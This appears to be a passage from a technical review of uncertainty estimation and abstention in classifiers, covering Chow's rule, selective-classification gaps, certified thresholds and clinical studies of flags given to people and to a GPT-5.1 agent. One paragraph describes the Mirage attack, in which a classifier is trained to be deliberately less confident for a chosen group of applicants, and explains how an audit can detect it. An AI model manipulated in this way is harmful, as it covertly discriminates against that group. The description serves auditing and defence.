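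They then rejected the most uncertain predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. Total uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the average difference was only about 0.8 percentage points. Total uncertainty from the ensemble also beat the confidence of a single model on 12 datasets. In this test, training several models improved the warning slightly, but using only the epistemic part usually lost some of that gain.

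The choice of classifier matters too. Detavernier and De Bock also tested generative forests, which are related to random forests, without an artificial shift. Epistemic uncertainty beat total uncertainty on six of the 14 datasets. On one dataset about students' exam results, it scored 0.938, against 0.875 for total uncertainty. They did not publish a similar table for generative forests under shift. Neither random forests nor generative forests are deep networks.

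A score that does not split uncertainty did best on nine datasets in the shifted test. It measures how far the fitted probabilities inside the naive Bayes model could change before the predicted class changes. A prediction that stays the same under large changes counts as more reliable. The method does not require an estimate of how different the new data are, but so far it exists only for certain kinds of classifier.

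*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested a system that combines different kinds of input, some of which did not match each other. The epistemic score was especially weak. Its AUROC for identifying unreliable cases was 0.588, compared with 0.790 for the aleatoric score and 0.806 for both together. As the share of mismatched inputs rose from 25% to 75%, the epistemic score's performance approached chance. The aleatoric score in this test measures problems on the input side, which gave it a direct advantage.

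### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the warning had to find. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compared mutual information with softmax confidence on small photographs. Confidence was better for rejecting errors on familiar images, some of which come from ambiguity that mutual information leaves out. Mutual information was better for detecting out-of-distribution images.

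Under distribution shift, a classifier can lose information it needs, as when cloud hides the ground or inputs contradict each other. More training data may not supply that information, so a warning that ignores aleatoric uncertainty can miss many of the resulting errors. An epistemic score is better suited to an unusual patient whose measurements are complete. Most real shifts combine these problems, which favours using total uncertainty unless a developer has evidence that ambiguity contributes little to the errors.

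The models in an ensemble must also be able to disagree. The Alzheimer's study trained each member in full on a different sample of the data, a method it chose because it produced more varied internal features than three alternatives. In the satellite and ultrasound studies, the ensemble members shared most of the network. Their results are a reason to doubt ensembles of this kind under shift, but they provide little evidence about networks trained separately.

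The shifts also differed greatly in severity, with accuracy falling by 13 percentage points in the Alzheimer's study and by 69 under the heaviest cloud. If most answers are still right, a warning can improve the remaining answers by removing a limited number of errors. Under the heaviest cloud, even a perfect warning would have to reject the 85% of answers that were wrong, so it may be more useful to stop using the classifier until the cloud clears.

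A method with higher epistemic uncertainty does not necessarily respond more strongly to a shift. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), Monte Carlo dropout had the highest epistemic uncertainty on one shifted dataset of speech sounds, but BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, showed the largest increase. A developer who changes the method therefore has to set a new threshold on familiar data and repeat the shift test.

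## Setting the threshold for a flag

An uncertainty score only ranks inputs, so a developer has to choose the score above which the system flags an input. The right threshold depends on how much effort a review takes, how much harm a mistake does and how far the developer can trust the score.

### Weighing a review against a mistake

Suppose a review by a person costs 5 and a wrong answer costs 100, in any unit. If the classifier's answer has an error probability of $p$, accepting it costs $100p$ on average. A review is cheaper when

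$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a mistake}} = \frac{5}{100} = 5\%$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes. If a mistake costs 1, the system should reject an input when its highest class probability is at most 1 minus the cost of a review.

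Errors in the probabilities matter only when they move an input across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for review is 0.2 and the system accepts any answer with a probability above 80%, so it treats 88% and 96% the same.

The simple version assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 2% of these cases wrong, a review costs 5 + 2 = 7, and the threshold rises to 7%.

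Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. Developers can use this to quickly check the classifier's probabilities. Suppose lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% flags 200 more inputs. Each has a predicted error probability between 5% and 10%, so about 10 to 20 of the answers should be wrong. If 50 are wrong according to the labels, the classifier is overconfident in that range and a 5% threshold will accept too many inputs.

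### What the split can add

Chow's rule uses only total uncertainty. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) shows that this remains true for a classifier that averages several plausible models. When all mistakes are equally bad, the rule measures total uncertainty as one minus the highest averaged class probability, so it does not distinguish uncertainty the models share from disagreement between them.

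They also derive a rule that uses only epistemic uncertainty, but it has a different goal. It minimises regret, which is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true class probabilities. When every mistake costs the same, the epistemic score is

$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k} - \max_k \bar p_k$$

The score is 0.49 when half the models give 99/1 and half give 1/99, and zero when all give 50/50. It is also zero if one model gives 95/5 and another gives 85/15, because both models choose the same class, so knowing which one was right would not change the answer. The averaged error probability is still 10%, so Chow's rule would flag this input.

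With logarithmic loss, the same derivation gives mutual information. Franc and Paplham use this result to argue that a measure can fail the formal requirements set by Wimmer and colleagues and still be the best one for minimising regret. They tested the rule only on simulated regression problems, averaging 3,000 trials for each size of training set. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every size, as expected since it was designed to minimise regret, but total uncertainty did almost as well when training data were scarce.

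Regret becomes the right goal when the reviewer cannot resolve the ambiguity either. An ideal expert would know the true class probabilities but see the same blurred picture as the classifier. This expert's expected error rate is the aleatoric part of the error probability, so a review costs 5 plus 100 times that part. A review is cheaper than accepting the classifier's answer only if the epistemic part exceeds 5%. Sending this expert a picture on which all the models give 50/50 would waste the review fee of 5. If the reviewer can order another test that resolves the ambiguity, total uncertainty is again the right score. Splitting the uncertainty can also help when the system can respond in more than one way, such as by taking a new picture or asking a specialist.

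Unreliable probabilities are another reason to look at the split. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact class probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. For example, a true error probability of 5% might be stated as 3% for cats and 8% for trucks.

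Disagreement between models can correct the probabilities in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 held-out answers each have a stated error probability of 4%, and a developer divides them into halves with high and low mutual information. If 50 answers in the high half are wrong and 15 in the low half, the actual error rates are 10% and 3%, and a developer with a 5% threshold should flag only the high half. If the rates are equal, mutual information doesn't help with this decision. Hoarau's proof implies that they will be equal for a model with perfect epistemic calibration, so the split helps only when the model's probabilities are wrong and the error varies with disagreement.

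### Why abstention falls short of the ideal

Moving a threshold cannot repair a bad ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, published in October 2025, Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. If a classifier has an accuracy of $a$ on all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

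$$\text{ideal accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

For a classifier with 90% accuracy, this gives the following curve.

| Coverage | Ideal accuracy among answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 90% |

The selective-classification gap is the difference between ideal and actual accuracy at a given coverage. If a classifier answers 80% of inputs and gets 96% of those right, when the ideal is 100%, the gap is 4 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess area under the risk–coverage curve. Lehmann and colleagues used this measure for satellite images. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources.

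| Source | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Even the best possible classifier gets some inputs wrong | Several labels per input, to measure the ambiguity |
| A limited model | The network misses patterns that a better one would learn | A larger or better pretrained network |
| Ranking | Some wrong answers get more confidence than right ones | An ensemble, or a score learned from the network's features |
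| Small samples | The estimated accuracy and threshold vary by chance | More held-out data |
| Training and shift | Training stops short of the best solution, or the data change | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

Ambiguity alone can make the ideal unattainable. Suppose a classifier gets all of the clear inputs right, which are 80% of the total, and half of the ambiguous ones, which are the other 20%. Its accuracy is 90%, so the ideal at 90% coverage is 100%. But whatever score it uses, half of the ambiguous inputs it accepts will be wrong, so the best accuracy it can reach at that coverage is 85/90, or 94.4%.

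The five sources add up to an upper limit on the gap, so they do not show exactly how much each contributes. The formula for the limited model is also doubtful. In the two-class case, it compares the probability that the answer is right with the probability of the positive class, so a perfect classifier would receive the maximum penalty for every clear negative case. The experiments avoid this problem because they measure the gap as a whole.

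One of Rabanser and Papernot's main findings is that rescaling confidence barely helps. A method that lowers all confidence values but keeps their order will accept the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling always keeps the order with two classes, but can change it with more, as they show with two inputs. Logits of −2, −3 and −3 give a confidence of 57.6%, and logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 give 51.2%. Dividing all logits by three changes these confidences to 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input now ranks higher.

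They argue that such swaps are rare. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), includes an earlier version of this work and reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. For a small network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but the average gap only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five reduced the gap to 0.065. For ResNet-18, the gap was 0.033 before and after temperature scaling and 0.026 with an ensemble. The effect of temperature is not always negligible, though. In the *probly* benchmark, temperature scaling lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet.

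Rescaling is still useful for Chow's rule because it determines which combination of coverage and accuracy a 5% threshold selects, even though it hardly changes which combinations are available.

Changing the order helps only if the new order is better. The thesis recommended sorting confidence into bins and adjusting each class's logits separately. The later paper advises against both for selective prediction, citing evidence that they make the ranking worse. Binning, for example, gives many inputs the same score, so the choice among them is effectively random.

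Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test of whether a ranking can improve. They trained a small second network to predict from the classifier's features which answers would be wrong. If it predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information missing from the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted mistakes clearly better than softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but only slightly better than an ensemble. On photographs of car models, only the ensemble consistently left little room for improvement.

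The gap also grew under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, the average gap rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 under the strongest corruption. Some of this increase comes from the larger number of errors, since even a random ranking's average gap rises from 0.05 to 0.25 when accuracy falls from 95% to 70%.

### False alarms when new classes are rare

A threshold that looks strict can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of which belong to classes the classifier never saw in training. If the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, it wrongly flags the other 495. If it misses 60% of the new-class inputs, which is close to the miss rates Li and colleagues measured for single networks, it correctly flags only 40.

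| | Flags 40% of new-class inputs | Flags 90% of new-class inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| New-class inputs flagged | 40 | 90 |
| New-class inputs missed | 60 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are new-class | 7.5% | 15.4% |

Even if a score caught all 100, only 16.8% of flagged inputs would come from new classes, because familiar inputs are 99 times as common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs came from new classes, the 40% detector's share would rise to 47% with the same score and threshold. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often new classes will turn up.

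Some of the 495 flags on familiar inputs are justified because the classifier got those inputs wrong. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested warning scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. One entropy threshold flagged 603 of 10,000 familiar images, and the classifier had misclassified 290 of those 603, or 48%. If the same share applied here, about 238 of the 495 flags would mark errors. Together with the 40 flags on new-class inputs, 52% of all flags would be justified.

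A low share of justified flags can also be acceptable when mistakes are expensive. If a review costs 5 and a mistake costs 100, the 535 reviews cost 2,675 and catching the 40 new-class inputs saves 4,000. The warning therefore saves more than it costs even if every other flag is a false alarm.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Developers often don't know how much harm an error would do, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes. They can instead set a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. A threshold can meet that limit on held-out data by luck, so risk-controlled selection uses an upper bound on the true error rate. Gogulapati's version has four steps.

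1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels of the calibration data, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with some small, fixed probability.
4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most examples. If there is none, flag everything.

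A developer who tests only one threshold and wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% needs 59 accepted examples without an error, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each must be allowed a smaller chance of doing so, which requires more data. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and amount of calibration data, and divided the 5% chance of passing by luck by 315. Certifying a threshold then takes 171 accepted examples without an error.

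The study tested whether the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class improves on softmax confidence and entropy. The combined score comes from a logistic regression on all three signals. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors and the share of test images accepted by a threshold certified for a 5% error rate.

| Score | AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
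|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding the distance made the warning worse, especially among the most trusted answers. The half of the test images with the lowest scores contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combined score. The combined score's error probabilities were still slightly better calibrated than those of a combination without the distance, so good calibration again did not mean a good ranking.

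The result comes from one training run on one dataset, and a full Mahalanobis distance might do better. The study did not test ShiftGuard on shifted or unfamiliar images, so the result is evidence against adding this distance to catch errors on familiar data, but little evidence about whether it helps detect new classes. The study also used a single network, so it did not test mutual information.

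With 1,000 calibration images, the certified entropy threshold had an error rate of 2.05% on the test images, well below the 5% target, so the guarantee was conservative. But limiting the average error rate does not identify the threshold with the lowest total cost. The totals below apply the costs of 5 and 100 to Gogulapati's counts for entropy and assume that reviewers are always right.

| Coverage | Images reviewed | Errors accepted | Total cost |
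|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 708 | 70,800 |
| 94.0% (certified for 10%) | 603 | 418 | 44,815 |
| 84.8% (certified for 5%) | 1,518 | 174 | 24,990 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 98 | 19,800 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 43 | 19,300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 25,800 |

In the table, cost is lowest at 70% coverage, although almost 85% would still meet the 5% guarantee. The many easy images keep the average error rate low even when the threshold admits much riskier ones. The classifier misclassified 76 of the 482 images between 80% and 84.8% coverage, or 16%, which is about three times the error rate at which a review becomes worth its cost. A developer who knows the costs should therefore use them to set the threshold, and treat the guarantee as an additional check.

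Conformal prediction is a related, better-known method. It returns a list of classes that contains the correct class with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. With 999 calibration examples, the developer computes one minus the probability of the correct class for each example and takes the 950th smallest value. If this value is 0.80, the list for a new input includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. Class probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% give a list of one class, while 70%, 25% and 5% give a list of two. The system can then flag every input whose list does not contain exactly one class.

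The 95% applies to all lists together and does not limit the error rate among the unflagged answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 lists contain a single class, so their answers are not flagged, and 50 of the 1,000 leave out the correct class. If all 50 are single-class lists, 6.25% of the unflagged answers are wrong. A developer who wants to limit that rate needs risk-controlled selection.

### When the calibration data no longer match

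These guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same population. Gogulapati points out that this was impossible to verify even for CIFAR-10, where calibration images came from the official training set and test images from the test set.

Suppose a developer certifies a threshold to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%, and it accepts 95% of familiar inputs with a 4% error rate. If 100 of 10,000 inputs then come from new classes and the threshold accepts 60 of them, the overall error rate among accepted answers rises to 4.6%, still within the limit. If 1,000 come from new classes and it accepts 600, the rate is 10.3%, more than twice the limit. The original calculation was correct, but it no longer applies because the mix of inputs has changed.

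A developer can track the share of flagged inputs without needing labels, and investigate when it changes. In this example, the share rises from 5% on familiar data to 8.5% when a tenth of the inputs come from new classes. A steady share is weaker evidence that the inputs are still familiar, because the score may not respond to new ones.

If the shift only changes how common familiar cases are, reweighting the calibration data can help. Suppose older patients make up 20% of the calibration data but 60% of the patients at a new hospital. Each older patient's case should then have a weight of 3, and each younger patient's case a weight of 0.5. The developer can also repeat the calibration with labelled data from the new hospital. Reweighting cannot help with a new class, because the calibration data contains no examples of it.

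Limiting errors also doesn't control which people the system refuses to answer. Rabanser's thesis describes an attack called Mirage, in which a dishonest lender trains a classifier to be less confident about a chosen group of applicants while keeping its answers accurate. The lender can then send the group to a lengthy review and blame the model's uncertainty. An auditor can detect this by checking calibration within the group, because the classifier will be right much more often than its confidence suggests. This works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the group, so developers should record flag rates and calibration for each group.

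### Separate scores for dangerous mistakes

When some mistakes are much worse than others, a single score may flag the wrong cases. *Not Just How Much, But Where*, published by Toure and Stephens in February 2026, tests a separate epistemic score for each class on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The score divides the variance of a class's probability by twice the average probability, which gives rare classes more weight.

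Toure and Stephens used 39,970 photographs of the retina in four grades of severity, the highest two of which require treatment. They trained a Bayesian network and ran each image through it 30 times, with a different plausible set of weights each time. Their warning score was the higher of the epistemic scores for the two severe grades. For each level of coverage, they measured the share of accepted severe cases that the network had classified as mild or healthy. The table gives this share averaged over all levels of coverage and at 80% coverage.

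| Score | Average share missed | Share missed at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Variance, severe grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Per-class score, severe grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

Mutual information did better than entropy here, unlike in many of the tests on ordinary errors, and concentrating on the severe grades helped further. But at 80% coverage, the network still missed 30% of the severe cases it answered, so even the best of these scores would not make it safe to use without further review.

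The advantage also depended on how the researchers generated the plausible models. With Monte Carlo dropout, the per-class score averaged 0.419, almost the same as mutual information at 0.425. A different score did much better, at 0.197. It is high only when a mild and a severe grade are both uncertain and their probabilities move in opposite directions from one pass to the next. This score was also the best with an ensemble of five networks, but it was only slightly better than mutual information with the original Bayesian network. A developer therefore has to compare such scores using the estimation method that the deployed system will use.

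The comparison of ten scores left out the simplest one for unequal costs, the average probability of a severe grade. If missing a severe case has a cost of 100 and a review has a cost of 5, a system about to report a mild grade should request a review whenever that probability exceeds 5%. This is Chow's rule applied to one kind of mistake, and it doesn't require splitting the uncertainty. Without that comparison, the study shows that a warning should focus on the dangerous classes, but it doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty is necessary for this.

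## Acting on flags in hospitals and vehicles

A flag prevents harm only if it leads to a better decision than the classifier's own answer. Hospital staff can respond to a flag by taking another image, running a different test or asking a specialist, but a moving car usually has to respond automatically.

### Matching the response to the uncertainty

Splitting uncertainty is useful in practice because the two kinds call for different responses. If an X-ray is blurred, taking another may settle the diagnosis. If it is sharp but shows a condition that was rare in the training data, a second X-ray will be just as unlike the training images, and the patient needs a specialist. Once the specialist has labelled the image, it can go into the next training set. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws the same distinction in its design principles for medical AI.

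| Aleatoric | Epistemic | Response in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Use the answer, but check a random sample for confident errors |
| High | Low | Repeat the image or order a different kind of test |
| Low | High | Withhold the answer, ask a specialist and keep the labelled case for training |
| High | High | Repeat the image, then compute both numbers again |

When aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both high, retaking the image is a sensible first step because blur can raise epistemic uncertainty too. If epistemic uncertainty stays high on a sharp image, the patient still needs a specialist. Repeating the image won't help when two diseases look alike on every X-ray and only a different kind of test can separate them. New training data would help only later patients.

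The split also has to be accurate enough to be worth using. Suppose a hospital has 100 flagged cases, of which 60 have blurred images and 40 show unfamiliar conditions. A repeat image costs 1 and a specialist costs 5. Sending every case straight to the right place costs 60 + 200 = 260. Repeating every image first, then sending the 40 unfamiliar cases to a specialist, costs 100 + 200 = 300. If the split sends 20% of each group to the wrong place first, the total is 328, which is more than repeating every image. With these costs, the split has to send about 88% of each group to the right place first to save money.

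### More examples or another measurement

Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, turned the two remedies into a procedure.

1. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of a new input from the cheapest measurements. While it is too high, label more training examples that resemble the input and retrain the model.
2. Once it is low enough, compute the aleatoric uncertainty. If that is too high, add the next, more expensive kind of measurement and return to step 1.
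3. Answer when both numbers are below their thresholds.

One test of the procedure used an insect collection with photographs, locations and DNA sequences. For one beetle, the model started with 1,000 labelled photographs and needed 17,000 before its epistemic uncertainty was low enough. Its aleatoric uncertainty was still too high, so the procedure added the location. The model then needed 14,000 examples, and its aleatoric uncertainty remained too high. With DNA, both uncertainties fell below their thresholds after 3,000 examples. For a second beetle, a photograph and a location were enough.

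The table gives results on 5,000 test insects after training on 20,000 examples.

| Measurements | Accuracy on all insects | Insects answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and location | 56% | 208 | 95.2% |
| DNA | 90.3% | 4,349 | 95.6% |

The better measurement raised coverage from 4% to 87% at about the same accuracy. This is good evidence that uncertainty which looks irreducible with one kind of data can shrink with another. It is weaker evidence for using the split to choose a remedy, because the experiment did not include a comparison with a procedure guided by total uncertainty. DNA identifies most insects, so sequencing whenever the model is unsure might have worked as well. A hospital can label thousands of extra scans between versions of the classifier, but not while a patient waits.

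Hoarau and colleagues, like de Jong and colleagues, do not accept a high correlation between the two uncertainty estimates as proof that the split has failed. With their own method, the correlation was about 0.89 on CIFAR-10 but absent on some tabular datasets. This argument does not address the experiments in which researchers varied the amount of data or label noise and the wrong estimate changed.

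### What prescribers want to see

Even a correct split is useful only if the people who receive the flags respond differently to each kind. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs in *The Clinician's Veto*. The survey described two scenarios in which an AI system had passed a case to a clinician for review. In one, the case itself was ambiguous, and in the other, the system had seen too few similar cases. The survey did not use the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

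About 60% of the clinicians said the scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have treated them the same way. For the ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the clinical data without a recommendation. For the unfamiliar case, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9%, still less than half, wanted the data without a recommendation.

These are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, and no patient's treatment depended on them. The clinicians also knew from the scenarios where the uncertainty came from. A real system has to estimate this, and a clinician who sees a list of competing options for an unfamiliar case may not realise that the right one is missing.

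LaRocco and colleagues also want the split to influence who is responsible when a patient comes to harm. They suggest that responsibility falls more naturally on the clinician when the uncertainty was aleatoric, and on the developer when it was epistemic. The available formulas for the split are a poor basis for assigning responsibility. In Kirsch's experiment, averaging the networks in groups turned epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, although the overall prediction stayed the same. Under the proposed rule, a similar choice of architecture could shift responsibility from the developer to the clinician.

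### A chest X-ray classifier that reports to an AI agent

A flag may also go to another AI system. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 137,593 chest X-rays from Aachen to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the left lung. They ran each image through the network 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and used the standard deviation of the 30 probabilities for each finding as its epistemic score. The square of this score is the epistemic part of the variance split for that class.

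To test how the epistemic score responded to training, they first trained ten networks for 150 rounds each, using from 0.1% to 100% of the images. More data lowered the score, as the textbook definition requires. But in every network the score reached a minimum and then rose as training continued, along with the error on held-out images. A high epistemic score can therefore mean that training went on too long, in which case the first remedy is to stop earlier.

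Next, they tested whether the score helps find the classifier's mistakes. Confidence alone, measured as the distance of the probability from 50%, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the dropout score raised this to 0.77. The gain was small (0.023 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.033) but unlikely to be due to chance. However, confidence came from a single pass without dropout, and the comparison did not include total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which might have given a similar gain if computed from the same 30 passes.

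The main experiment used 500 X-rays and an agent built on GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. For each finding, the agent either accepted the classifier's answer or escalated, which meant ordering a next step such as a second reading by a radiologist or a CT scan. Hauke and colleagues varied two things:

- The agent received information from the prediction alone, or from the prediction and the dropout uncertainty.
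- It received this information as raw numbers or as a flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal".

When given raw numbers that included the uncertainty, the agent escalated 63% of the classifier's wrong answers, which was no better than the best possible use of the prediction alone. It escalated 79% when given a flag that a logistic regression computed from the same numbers.

The researchers then looked at the findings with above-median uncertainty, which they called unreliable. The agent escalated 66% of these when given raw numbers and 84% when given the flag. Confident misdiagnoses, where the agent accepted a wrong answer, fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Little changed on the other half.

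The fall from 8.5% to 2.7% measures the effect of presentation, not of adding epistemic uncertainty, because the agent had the uncertainty in both cases. A flag computed from the prediction alone, without dropout, raised the share of errors the agent caught by 11 percentage points over the raw prediction, compared with 16 points when uncertainty was included. Much of the benefit therefore came from computing the flag for the agent.

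If the percentages refer to all unreliable findings, the agent escalated 180 more of every 1,000 and accepted 58 fewer wrong answers, or about three extra escalations for each error avoided. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a review and 100 for a mistake, the avoided errors far outweigh the extra reviews. But 27 of the 160 answers the agent still accepted were wrong, and a 17% error rate is too high for a doctor to rely on those answers unchecked.

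Hauke and colleagues chose the flag's threshold to maximise the share of errors flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. This rule doesn't account for how common errors are or how much harm each one does, so a hospital should set its own threshold. They also used the dropout score both to define the "unreliable" group and to help compute the flag, which slightly favours their result.

The study has considerable limits. All the images came from one institution, and the training and test images came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test a distribution shift. GPT-5.1 also wrote the doctors' request notes, using the images and the correct grades. The researchers read the agent's decisions from a structured field, and no clinician took part or judged whether the next steps were sensible. A stronger language model might also make better use of raw numbers.

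### What people do with an uncertainty display

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Experiments suggest that showing human readers a model's uncertainty changes their decisions but does not always improve them.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists. Each checked 200 pictures of filled medicine bottles against a reference picture, half of them with AI help. For 15 pharmacists, the AI showed only whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 predictions made with dropout. The classifier's real accuracy was 98.46%, but the researchers selected cases so that it was right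 only 79% of the time, to see how people handle its errors.

The pharmacists made the right decision in 91.3% of cases without help, 93.1% with the uncertainty histogram and 94.2% with the plain AI. Overall accuracy was therefore slightly lower with the histogram than with the plain AI. The result is different when the two kinds of error are counted separately, using the trial's rates for each kind of case.

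| Errors per 100 bottles | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug accepted | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right drug rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

The histogram made pharmacists more cautious. They accepted about half as many wrong drugs as they did with the plain AI, but rejected more correct ones. This is probably an improvement, since a wrong drug can injure a patient and a needless rejection requires only a second check.

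Lester and colleagues also report that the histogram protected against bad advice. When the AI recommended accepting a wrong drug, pharmacists made the right decision 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference is between 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30. The two groups were also made up of different people, with average ages of about 36 and 43. The trial is better evidence that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious than that it helped them resist the AI's confident errors.

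The other obvious design is to hide doubtful predictions. Simulations usually assume that when a system abstains, people decide as well as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. When the system withheld a prediction, it displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

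The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the warning was almost perfect. The system withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table gives results for the conditions where the system would withhold its prediction.

| Setting | Right decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
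| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The three causes can occur together, and a prediction shown for one may also have drawn attention away from the others.

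Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference from the baseline. Fatigue can't explain why withholding predictions reduced only one kind of error, because both AI groups had already done the cases without AI.

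The threshold in Chow's rule depends on the reviewer's error rate on flagged cases, which was 45% here. With a review fee of 5 and a mistake costing 100, each review costs an average of 5 + 45 = 50, so a review is worthwhile only when the classifier is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Using the clinicians' 38% error rate without AI would lower the threshold to 43%. A developer should set the threshold using the error rate measured after people have seen the flag.

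Several smaller studies found that people trust uncertain systems too readily. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a classifier's answers for blood cells and their uncertainty scores. The experts agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those answers had low uncertainty, so the experts had no reason to object based on the scores. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) ran a breast cancer experiment with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores raised trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy.

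Trust and speed are poor measures of success. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on spinal scans. Showing them the network's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and shortened each review from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are welcome if the outlines were good, but they are dangerous if the physicians overlooked faults.

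In one design for breast screening, a network estimates the probability of cancer and, when it is confident, decides alone whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores for the network, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). Their data covered 41,469 Dutch examinations of 15,522 women from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

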